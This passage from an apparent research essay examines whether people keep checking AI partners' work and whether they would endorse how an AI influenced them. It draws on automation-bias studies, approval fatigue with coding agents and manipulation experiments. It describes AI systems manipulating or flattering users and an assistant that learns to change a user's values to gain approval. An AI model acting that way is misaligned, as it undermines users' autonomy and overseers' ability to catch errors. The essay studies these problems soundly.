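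Kong and colleagues found the second pattern in ChatBench, a data set in which people answered exam questions before and after seeing an AI's response. People were right 61.2% of the time alone and 82.4% with help. Teams using GPT-4o scored 85.1%, below the model's 88.4% alone. Teams using the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b scored 79.5%, about the same as the model's 78.7% alone. The estimated overlap was 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, far too low for double-counting to make people worse than they were alone. The data also ruled out the possibility that people ignored overlap completely. The main problem was that people gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved.

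Workers followed GPT-4o in 70% of disagreements. Kong and colleagues simulated a rule that used the worker's stated confidence and the AI's accuracy on each question to choose the answer more likely to be correct. It followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements and raised the team's score to 87.7%. With Llama, the weaker AI, the same rule scored 1.4 points below the real workers. Kong and colleagues think the workers did better because they could read and judge the AI's reasoning, while the rule used only those two numbers. If they are right, at least some workers followed or rejected Llama for good reasons.

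## Is the human still checking the AI's work?

People can judge an AI partner's reasoning only if they read it, and they often stop reading it. When they stop, they still have the power to override the AI, and may have the skill to catch its errors, but they use neither.

A person is complacent if they check an automated system less often than they should, given how often it makes errors and how serious those errors are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related tendency, automation bias, as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it.

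### How much checking is enough?

Someone who rarely checks isn't necessarily complacent. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki's (2000) objection that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". A careful operator who looks at a gauge every 20 seconds, the best interval given their other work, will still miss about half of the faults that last 10 seconds. Anyone who calls an operator complacent has to show that a well-informed person would have looked more often.

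A check is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, a check costs *c* and catches a wrong answer with probability *d*, and an uncaught error costs *L*, checking pays when

*p* > *c* / (*d* × *L*).

Suppose a check in the 1,000-case example takes 3 minutes, catches three quarters of wrong answers and never overturns a right one. Suppose also that each uncaught error wastes an hour. The break-even error rate is then 3/(0.75 × 60) = 6.7%. The AI is wrong in 10% of cases, so checking every answer is better than checking none.

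The person can do better still, because they know whether the AI agreed with their first answer. The AI was wrong in 60 of the 320 cases where they disagreed (19%) and 40 of the 680 where they agreed (5.9%). A well-informed person would therefore check every disagreement and none of the agreements.

**What checking is worth in the 1,000-case example, compared with always following the AI unchecked (invented data)**

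| What the person checks | Time spent | Errors caught | Time saved | Net gain |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Everything | 50 hours | 75 | 75 hours | 25 hours |
| Disagreements only | 16 hours | 45 | 45 hours | 29 hours |
| Agreements only | 34 hours | 30 | 30 hours | −4 hours |

By this standard, someone who checks only 100 of the disagreements is complacent. But if the AI made 10 errors instead of 100, with six in the 302 disagreements and four in the 698 agreements, it would be wrong in 2% of disagreements and 0.6% of agreements, and a person would be right never to check. If each error then led to 10 hours of lost time, the break-even rate would fall to 0.67%, and checking the disagreements would again save time.

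The calculation assumes that people know the AI's error rate, but someone who never checks can't find out that it has changed. If each error wastes an hour, checking 59 random answers without finding a mistake would make them at least 95% confident that the rate was below 6.7%. So even a person with a very good AI has a reason to check occasionally.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies similar reasoning to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. In the model, the best pattern of looking did not depend on the automation's reliability. This could happen if missing a failure is so harmful that frequent looking is worthwhile at every level of reliability considered. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, they found greater losses from the monitoring behaviour of people with constant, highly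 reliable automation.

### Missed failures and unopened evidence

The first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance came from a flight simulation on a personal computer. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people steer and manage fuel by hand for four 30-minute sessions while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice the malfunctions the system missed. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between low and high every 10 minutes for others.

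After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently whatever the reliability, so those who missed failures had probably shifted their attention to steering and fuel. That may have been sensible for people with reliable automation. It is harder to defend for those whose automation was constantly poor, but detection rates alone can't show whether the shift was sensible, because they don't measure how often people checked the automation.

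Later experiments measured more directly how much people checked. In simulations of an industrial plant, an automated aid diagnoses a fault, and the operator can open the readings that would confirm or contradict the diagnosis before acting. If confirming a diagnosis takes five readings and the operator opens two, they have checked 40% of the relevant evidence. Researchers can calculate this percentage for every diagnosis, including the right ones, so they don't have to wait for the aid to fail. But the standard is strict enough to count the person in the 1,000-case example as complacent for skipping 680 checks that weren't worth making.

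People who have experienced failures check more, but only for the kind of failure they have met. In Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 24 people trained on a plant simulation with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. Some experienced missed alarms in training, while the others only heard that failures might occur. The first group was less complacent about alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors (failing to act because no alarm sounded). They were no less complacent about diagnoses, and made as many commission errors (acting on wrong advice) as the others. An employer who trains doctors with scans on which the AI missed a tumour should therefore not expect them to check more carefully when it reports one that isn't there.

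### Seeded errors and other measures

Researchers can put mistakes, called seeded errors, in the AI's output on purpose to see whether the person catches them. This helps when a very good AI makes too few errors of its own to test the person, but too many seeded errors make people warier. If the AI makes only 10 errors in 1,000 cases, seeding 20 more would triple the error rate, yet 20 are still too few to measure one person's catch rate precisely. If that person caught 12 of the 20, the catch rate would be 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%.

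People often miss the first failure they meet and do better on later ones, so an average over 20 seeded errors probably overstates how well they would catch a rare real one. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey accounted for this by comparing people who met their first failure with people who met their second, and by varying how long they had worked with the aid beforehand. Researchers can also give each person a single seeded error and average over many people, but this reveals little about any one person.

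The share of seeded errors a person catches also doesn't show whether they missed the rest because they didn't open the evidence or because they misjudged it. Suppose two people each catch 30% of the errors. One opens the evidence in a third of cases and catches 90% of the errors in those cases, while the other opens the evidence in every case and catches 30%. More time or fewer cases might help the first person, but the second needs training or clearer evidence. Researchers can tell the two apart only by recording what each person opened as well as what they caught.

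When all the evidence is on one screen, researchers can't measure checking by what a person opens, but they can use eye tracking to see whether the person looked at the evidence. People can look at a number without taking it in, so eye tracking gives an upper limit on how much they checked. Reaction time is cheaper to record. Someone who approves a 300-word plan after two seconds hasn't read it, but someone who takes five minutes may have been doing something else.

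People can check an AI's work faster without becoming more or less accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of people verifying the work of AI agents, systems that carry out many steps by themselves. With the usual display, a long list of steps and summaries, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. The researchers then built an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

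A more basic problem with questionnaires is that people may not know they have stopped checking. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 12 people, found that users were often unaware of their lapses in overseeing agents. This matters for the best-known survey on the subject, by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon. In it, 319 people described more than 900 occasions on which they had used AI at work, and those who trusted its accuracy more reported thinking less critically about its output (reported in Al-Sibai, 2025, *Study Finds That People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills*). The survey can't show that trust caused the difference, or that anyone had lost an ability. People who trusted an accurate tool for a routine task may have been right to think less about its output.

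### Does more automation make failures worse?

If a person checks less because the automation does more, the team could be worse off when the automation fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The evidence for it comes largely from their 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

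The meta-analysis ranked systems by how much they automated. The stages of automation are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, and a system ranks higher if it does more at any stage or reaches a later one. For example, software that recommends a treatment ranks above software that only diagnoses. For each experiment, the researchers compared this order with the order of the results using Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two orders match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

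**Average relationship with more automation, from the 2014 meta-analysis**

| Result | Kendall's tau |
|---|---:|
| Performance when the automation worked | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people reported it | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | −0.29 |

More automation therefore went with better routine performance and worse performance after a breakdown. Tau measures how consistently the rankings agree, not how much worse people did. There was also less evidence on breakdowns than on routine work. Only nine experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found the expected decline.

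The link between more automation and worse performance after a breakdown was much more consistent (tau = −0.90) in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing actions. A common recommendation to keep people involved in choosing actions is based on this result. But only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the result is weak support for a general rule.

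Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect among licensed crews who carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of automation in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation rather than falling as predicted, and the expected effects on workload and on performance after failures did not appear.

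Wickens and colleagues reply that the "failure" was a valve that would not close, and that the automation guiding crews through procedures kept working. They also object that the study measured awareness by asking operators which readings were important, not what the readings were. The study did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. The operators themselves reported more trouble staying involved as automation increased.

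The point about the valve is strong, because working automation might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. It removes the best evidence against the effect in real control rooms but provides none for it. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis. The nine experiments that tested breakdowns measured what happened when automation stopped and people had to take over by hand. People know they have to act when their software stops, but they get no such warning when an AI partner gives a plausible wrong answer.

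### Experts and effort

People who know the task seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four that did not, experts did tasks from their own field. Three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found only weak evidence of the bias. Five of the studies that found it recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Workers there often work fast to earn more, and they had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend.

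Experts also defer to wrong AI advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and the important question was whether the share exceeded 25%. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of that threshold 67 times, correcting an error 29 times and abandoning a right answer 38 times. The study reports the rate of automation bias as 38/560, or about 7%. That looks low because in most of the 560 assessments the experts had no occasion to change their minds. Of the 67 switches, 57% were for the worse.

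Time pressure did not change the 7% rate of wrong switches, but when the experts followed wrong advice, their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. Counting only wrong switches would have missed this harm.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if correcting took extra work or if they had a more favourable view of AI. Both results fit the break-even calculation, since extra work makes checking less worthwhile and people with a favourable view of AI expect fewer errors. But somebody other than the reviewer usually suffers from the errors, so a reviewer who uses their own time rationally can still check far less than the patient or employer would want.

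### What an approval rate can show

Coding agents produce much larger records of checking, because many of them ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve requests without reading them. Another of its articles, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, calls this approval fatigue.

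They may well be, but the 97% doesn't establish it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous.

**Three reviewers with the same approval rate (invented data)**

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reads everything | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Skims | 4 | 26 | 97% |
| Rejects 30 at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |

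The approval rate depends mostly on how many requests deserve approval. Anthropic also reports that users rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, which shows that they don't accept everything automatically. But reasonable people can disagree about the approach a plan takes, so we would expect even someone who read plans and commands with equal care to reject plans more often than commands.

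To test whether people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers approved, but allowed six that testers rejected. If both had reviewed every command and behaved as they did separately, they would have stopped 943, so the testers would have added about half a percentage point.

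Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Users reject 3% of requests in ordinary work. If the testers rejected harmless requests about as often, 5% is little better than rejecting at random, but Anthropic doesn't report that rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have clicked fastest from the start.

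The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing to lose, and the results supported a change that Anthropic wanted to make to its own product. Developers protecting their own files would probably catch more than 13.6% of the dangerous commands. To match the automatic check, they would have to catch six or seven times as many, which seems unlikely. The developer Simon Willison, who accepts that constant requests for approval don't make people safe, pointed out that the automatic check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

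Some people fail to catch a dangerous command because the approval request contains too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain anything, so reading the request carefully gives the user no better grounds for approving it than clicking at once.

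An approval rate also leaves out actions that no longer require approval. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission requests, either entirely or for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with requests turned off. If people turn off the requests they always approve, the approval rate for the remaining requests could fall even though people are checking less overall.

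### Interruptions and later review

Users who stop approving each step may still watch the agent and interrupt it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic suggests that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent rather than given up oversight.

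This is plausible, but interruptions would rise somewhat even if people paid no more attention. Users who approve each step can object by rejecting a request, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once they turn requests off, they can object only by interrupting. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. And many interruptions aren't checks on the AI's work. Users were supplying corrections or missing technical context in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

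Fewer interventions can be the right response to better AI. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell by 39%, from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Assuming those tasks are typical of all sessions, whether people intervened more or less per failure depends on the initial success rate. A rise from 20% to 40% would mean a quarter fewer failures and fewer interventions per failure, while a rise from 40% to 80% would mean two thirds fewer failures and more interventions per failure. To judge whether people have become complacent, a researcher needs the error rate as well as the number of interventions.

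More worryingly, human involvement was less apparent on complex tasks, where mistakes are presumably more common. When developers built their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Claude classified these actions individually, so the figures don't include any review that happened elsewhere. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described setting limits in advance, following the work as it happened, or inspecting the result afterwards, depending on the risk, the time available and how much they trusted the agent.

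*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that inspecting results cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents while they run. If an action can't be undone, finding the mistake afterward is too late. But Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions in its sample as irreversible. An agent that asked permission only for those would make about eight requests per thousand actions, few enough for a person to read each one.

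## Would the human endorse the way they were influenced?

Someone who checks all of an AI partner's work may still not know how it has influenced them. In the cooking game, a player whose AI partner keeps blocking the onions can see every soup and the score, yet may think that switching to tomatoes was their own idea. If they learned that the blocking had led them to switch, they might resent it or be glad of the extra points.

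Counterfactual endorsement means that a person would approve of the AI's influence if they knew about it and could think it over. It is counterfactual because people often don't notice the influence, so they have no opinion of it to report.

### Approving one's own motives

The idea comes from philosophical work on free will and autonomy. Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires. In one of his examples, a drug addict who hates being addicted wants the drug but, as the political theorist Rostbøll explains, does not want to want it. A willing addict takes the same drug and is happy to want it. For Frankfurt, the willing addict acts freely even if they could not have resisted, so endorsing a desire is separate from being able to act otherwise.

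*Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999) sets out the two conditions in Gerald Dworkin's account of autonomy. People must identify with their beliefs, desires and values after reflecting on them critically, and nothing may have influenced them in a way that makes this identification "in some way alien to the individual". Someone hypnotised into loving their addiction would meet only the first condition. Vice argues that even people who meet both can lack autonomy. Dworkin did not restrict what an autonomous person may want, and allowed that they could choose to live by someone else's orders. So on his account, a person who lets an AI partner make every decision may still be autonomous.

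John Christman shifted attention to the history of a desire. *Autonomous by default* (Quante, 2012) describes how he built on Frankfurt and Dworkin but replaced identification with "non-alienation". People who reflect on how a desire arose don't have to approve of it, as long as they would not reject it. This is more realistic, since nobody chooses most of their tastes. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that, on accounts like these, endorsement does not count if the conditions effectively prevent reflection. By that standard, clicking "fine" with only two seconds to decide is not endorsement.

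People also disown motives that nobody else gave them. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, argues that theories based on endorsement have difficulty accounting for people who are alienated from something authentically theirs. Someone who deliberately eats a Twinkie, to borrow Killmister's example, may reject a craving that nobody else caused. A researcher who asks people to reconsider their choices should therefore expect some regrets unrelated to the AI.

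### What makes influence manipulative?

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, defines manipulation in a way that researchers can come close to testing. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move people's behaviour further from what they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. People are in these conditions if they have been shown all the available information relevant to the choice and have had enough time to think, given the difficulty of the choice. "Available" means available to humanity as a whole, for example on the public internet.

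These conditions are not ideal. Some relevant facts may not be public, and people have limited time, may reason badly, and may see the evidence without drawing the right conclusion. Tarsney allows for these flaws deliberately, because nobody knows what a perfectly rational and fully informed version of a person would choose. Developers who tried to steer people towards that choice would be promoting their own beliefs and values.

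To "endorse" something here means to judge it appropriate for one's actual circumstances. A player who doesn't know how the soups are scored might sensibly spend a few steps finding out. With full information they wouldn't have needed those steps, but they could still endorse having taken them.

This definition depends on effects, so nobody has to establish what an AI system intended. It also includes open influence, since people can know that an advert is meant to manipulate them and still fall for it. By contrast, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. A player who sees the AI blocking the onions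 and resents it would therefore be coerced rather than manipulated. For a study of agency, whether the player assents matters more than the label.

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that the choice of definition affects what researchers look for. If manipulation has to be hidden, they must decide whether that means hiding the intended result, the psychological mechanism or the way the message was produced. Klenk favours an "indifference criterion", under which influence is manipulative, roughly, if it is designed to work and not to show people good reasons. The cooking agent would probably count as manipulative, because it would teach or obstruct its partner depending on which earned more.

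Tarsney's definition concerns statements, but if we extend it to actions, the cooking agent might not count as manipulative. Players who learned that tomato soups earned double would probably endorse making them. They could still object to how the AI got them to make the soups, which is closer to Christman's concern with how a desire was formed.

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) groups possible objections to influence under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity, which means serving someone else's interests. Under agency, it lists removing options, penalizing or rewarding them, acting without consent, bypassing reason and using influence that is hard to resist. Blocking the onions removes an option, while a robot that holds a table still until its partner gives in penalizes one. Neither is automatically wrong, because people sometimes give up some agency willingly,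 as when they follow a recipe to make a good dinner.

### The disclosure test

Researchers can estimate endorsement by telling people how the AI influenced them and offering them the choice again. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before anyone meets the AI, record what they want from the task and what kinds of influence they would accept.
2. Randomly give each person an AI partner that steers or one that doesn't, and let them choose.
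3. Tell the steered people what the AI did to influence them, along with the facts relevant to the choice. Give the others the same facts and an equally long account of how their own AI partner worked.
4. Give everyone time to think, then have them choose again from the full list of options.
5. Compare how many people in each group change their choice.

Suppose 22 of 100 steered people change their choice, and so do 9 of 100 people in the control group. Some of the 22 would have changed their choice anyway, so we subtract the control group's 9 and estimate that 13 in 100 people reject the AI's influence strongly enough to change their choice. With groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3 to 23 in 100. Halving its width would take about 400 people per group.

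The 13 points are also hard to interpret without knowing how many people the AI swayed. If 70 of the steered people and 40 of the controls initially chose the option the AI favoured, it swayed about 30 people. If the 13 extra revisions all came from those 30, then 43% of the people it swayed rejected its influence. The other 17 may have kept their choice out of habit, or to avoid admitting that the AI had fooled them, rather than because they endorsed its influence.

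An AI partner may influence people even when nobody has told it to steer them, so it helps to add a control group that uses no AI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) compares AI told to steer people, AI without that instruction and a set of flip cards. On health topics, people were more likely to reverse their beliefs with the steering AI than with the other AI or the flip cards. The AI without the instruction also had an effect, since people who used it were less likely to strengthen their beliefs than people who used the flip cards.

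Researchers should ask for the second choice before people learn their score. A player who has just seen a record score may forgive the AI for blocking the onions, and one who has just lost may blame it for everything. In a study of teams whose results improve, asking afterwards would tilt the answers towards approval. Players do need to know that tomatoes earned double, because that is relevant to the choice. They don't need to know how many points they ended up with. (Researchers can ask again once the score is out, to see how much it changes people's minds.)

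They should also ask about the method separately from the result.

**How 100 steered people might respond to disclosure (invented data)**

| | Accept the method | Reject the method | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep their choice | 58 | 20 | 78 |
| Change their choice | 6 | 16 | 22 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

Counting only revised choices would miss the 20 people who still want tomatoes but object to how the AI got them to choose them. The remedy for these people is a different method, such as telling them the scoring rule. The six who accept the method but change their choice may just have received poor advice.

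### When people learn the AI's tactics

Most experiments that disclose an AI's tactics have done so before or during the conversation. They show how far knowing the tactics protects people from influence. Whether people would undo a choice they have already made is a related but separate question.

In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked an AI for advice on topics such as managing money. The researchers had secretly instructed the AI to push them towards something harmful, such as taking large financial risks. After the third reply, about half the participants saw a warning that the AI could be manipulative. From then on, they also saw labels on replies that used manipulative tactics, and could open each label to see the tactic and the hidden aim. Participants who received these disclosures moved 3.3 points towards the AI's aim on a 100-point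 scale, compared with 15.3 for those who didn't.

Most of the AI's influence therefore depended on people not knowing what it was doing. At the end, everyone learned the hidden aim and rated the advice again. Ratings fell in both groups, and on three of the five questions they fell further among people who had seen no disclosures. This is close to the disclosure test, but participants rated the advice again instead of choosing again. The AI also had a hidden aim in both groups, so the results can't separate a reaction to this AI's influence from a reaction to hearing about a hidden aim.

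Smith and colleagues could label the tactics because they had the AI plan each one before it wrote. When they tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human annotators agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. This is a serious practical problem for the disclosure test, because nobody programmed the cooking agent's tactics, and researchers would have to work them out before they could tell its partners.

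Disclosure can also weaken influence that relies on facts and evidence. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot instructed to persuade them to support a policy, using facts and without revealing that it was trying to persuade them.

**Movement towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, from Rauchfleisch and Jungherr**

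| What people saw | Average movement |
|---|---:|
| No disclosure | 12.6 |
| A label identifying the content as AI-generated | 13.1 |
| The same label plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. When people learned the AI's aim and instructions, its influence halved. People did not necessarily endorse the remaining 6.3 points of influence, because someone can know that another party is trying to influence them and still fail to resist.

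This seems to have happened in a study by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*. The 2,610 participants discussed real conflicts in their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had told to take their side. Throughout the conversation, some participants saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot slightly less than those who saw no banner, but the banner didn't reliably change how far they thought they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

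If researchers ran a disclosure test with that banner, few people would revise their views, and they would seem to endorse the flattery. But the banner described only what the chatbot might do. A proper disclosure would be specific: "You asked whether you were wrong to cancel the trip. We had told the chatbot to take your side whatever you said." If people kept their views after reading that, it would be better evidence that they endorsed the influence, though still not proof.

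### If the AI has changed what people value

An AI partner that changes people's values can also change whether they approve of its influence. Philosophers call a version of this problem the regress objection. If a desire is mine because I want to have it, something has to make that second desire mine too. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of response. Structural accounts, such as Frankfurt's, are based on how a person's desires fit together, while procedural accounts, such as Dworkin's and Christman's, are based on how those desires came about. An AI that changed both a desire and the person's attitude to it might leave the two consistent with each other, so researchers need to know how they came about.

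Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Suppose training rewards the assistant for Alice's future satisfaction. The assistant learns that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and approves of what the assistant did, although she would have been horrified when she first asked for help.

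In their model, a reward function *R*_θ gives the value a person in state of mind θ places on what the AI does, and the AI can change θ. In another example, the AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first push at −100 because he hasn't changed yet, but afterward he rates each further push at +100. Over three steps, his ratings add up to −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so an AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings as they occur will convert him.

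Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which ratings should count, and found problems with all of them. If only the final ratings count, the AI can influence people in any way that leads them to approve afterwards. A disclosure test that relied only on people's later judgement would have this flaw. If only the original ratings count, people may be held to values they would have outgrown. For example, if a patient initially approved of unhealthy ways of thinking, a therapy chatbot that followed that approval would encourage those ways of thinking.

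Their most cautious standard is unambiguous desirability. An AI's policy, meaning its way of acting, meets this standard if

EU_θ(policy) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every state of mind θ that the person could reach,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged from that state of mind. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to Alice both before and after. If she rates the soothing at −8 before and +6 after, it fails. If she rates cooking lessons at +5 and +7, they pass. But therapy that a patient rates at −1 before and +9 after also fails, even though changing how people see things is much of the point of therapy. Carroll and colleagues accept that doing nothing will often be the only policy that passes.

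For a study of one team, a reasonable compromise is to judge influence by both the goals people recorded at the start and their later judgement. Influence that meets both standards is acceptable. Where the two conflict, researchers should report the conflict and not automatically count it as a loss of agency.

The control group helps here too, because it shows how people's goals would have changed without steering. If 30% of steered people state different goals at the end and only 10% of controls do, the steering probably changed some people's values, and their approval deserves less weight. Researchers can also describe the AI's method to the controls and ask whether they would have accepted it. Steering hasn't changed the controls' values, but they lack any experience of it that might have given them a good reason to approve.

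### Reactions to the disclosure itself

Telling people that an AI influenced them may change their choice even if the AI's influence did not. Carroll and colleagues (2023) warn that asking people whether an AI changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions argued back more, and some may have dismissed good evidence because of its source.

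Researchers could measure the reaction to the news itself by telling some unsteered people, falsely, that the AI steered them. If 15 of 100 then change their choice, the estimate of how many of the steered group's 22 revisions go beyond that reaction falls from 13 to 7. The researchers would have to correct the lie afterwards, and an ethics committee might not allow it. A milder option is to vary the wording. "The AI stood in front of the onions for 40 steps" and "the AI manipulated you" could describe the same game. If many more people revise after reading the second sentence, the wording accounts for much of the result.

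Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what a person would choose under ideal conditions. Tarsney addresses this with semi-ideal conditions, which researchers can roughly create. He proposes comparing people's original choices, their choices after exposure to the AI, and the choices they endorse in semi-ideal conditions. Doing this for a whole AI system would take at least thousands of hours of people's time, because it would have to cover many people and many kinds of choice. Studying one choice in one kind of team would take much less time. For example, 200 people spending half an hour each would take 100 hours.

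Researchers can check whether half an hour is enough by randomly assigning participants different amounts of time. If 15% revise after five minutes, 22% after half an hour and 22% after a day, allowing more than half an hour probably won't help. Checking whether people have enough information is harder, and whoever selects the facts can also influence them. Letting participants look things up themselves reduces that risk.

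### Agreeing in advance

Another test of endorsement is whether people agreed to the influence beforehand. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' 2023 paper, people might ask a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics and be pleased when it does. Advance consent has an advantage over the disclosure test because people give it before the AI can change their values. It is also the only option when a decision can't be reversed.

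In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) studied how willing people are to hand over decisions. They had 243 people bargain over coloured chips in groups of three. Each group played three games with a different kind of AI help in each, and players decided on every turn whether to use it. An Advisor recommended a move, which the player could change or ignore. A Coach commented on the player's own plan. A Delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not veto the move.

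**Preferences and group results, from Zhu and colleagues**

| Kind of help | Would choose it for another game | Change in group gains |
|---|---:|---:|
| Advisor | 44% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 points |
| None | 21% | – |

The changes are in the percentage of the maximum possible gains that a group achieved, relative to 53.7% for groups without AI in an earlier experiment. Only the Delegate's effect was statistically significant (p = .033), but not after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = .10). The AI also took about 10 seconds of each 60-second turn to respond, which left players less time to consider the Advisor's and Coach's suggestions. So these results are weak evidence that giving up the veto helped.

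One participant liked the Advisor because "I still have full control", while another wrote, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." If consent is what matters, the second person lost nothing they wanted to keep. Zhu and colleagues describe the general preference for the Advisor as a mismatch between what people prefer and what performs best. But they deliberately didn't tell participants that the AI was better at the game, to avoid pushing them towards delegation. People may therefore have accepted or turned down the Delegate without knowing how much it would help, so their choices may show only what they prefer when they have to guess. Researchers could test informed consent better by telling a random half of participants about the AI's record and seeing whether more of them delegated.

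People who agree to delegate a task also haven't necessarily agreed to every method the AI might use. Someone who lets an AI partner plan the cooking has not obviously agreed to let it block the onions. The first step of the disclosure test therefore asks people beforehand which kinds of influence they would accept. But an AI may find a method that nobody thought to ask about, and then researchers can find out whether people accept it only by disclosing it later.

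Alice's case shows how the two tests can conflict. Her request that the assistant refuse fast food is advance consent, and her later request is an attempt to withdraw it. The first request counts under a strict consent test, but the second counts if we ask her again. It would help to agree at the start how she can change her mind, for example by having the assistant wait a day before it gives in. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar delay for the Delegate, so that the player has a short time to veto its move.

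## Do people notice when control has moved to the AI?

People can object to an AI partner's influence only if they notice it. The obvious way to check is to ask how much control they feel they have. Psychologists call this feeling of control over one's actions and their effects the sense of agency.

### Measuring felt control

Most studies ask participants to rate how strongly they agree with statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." These ratings are easy to collect, but participants give them after the task and may base them on how well it went.

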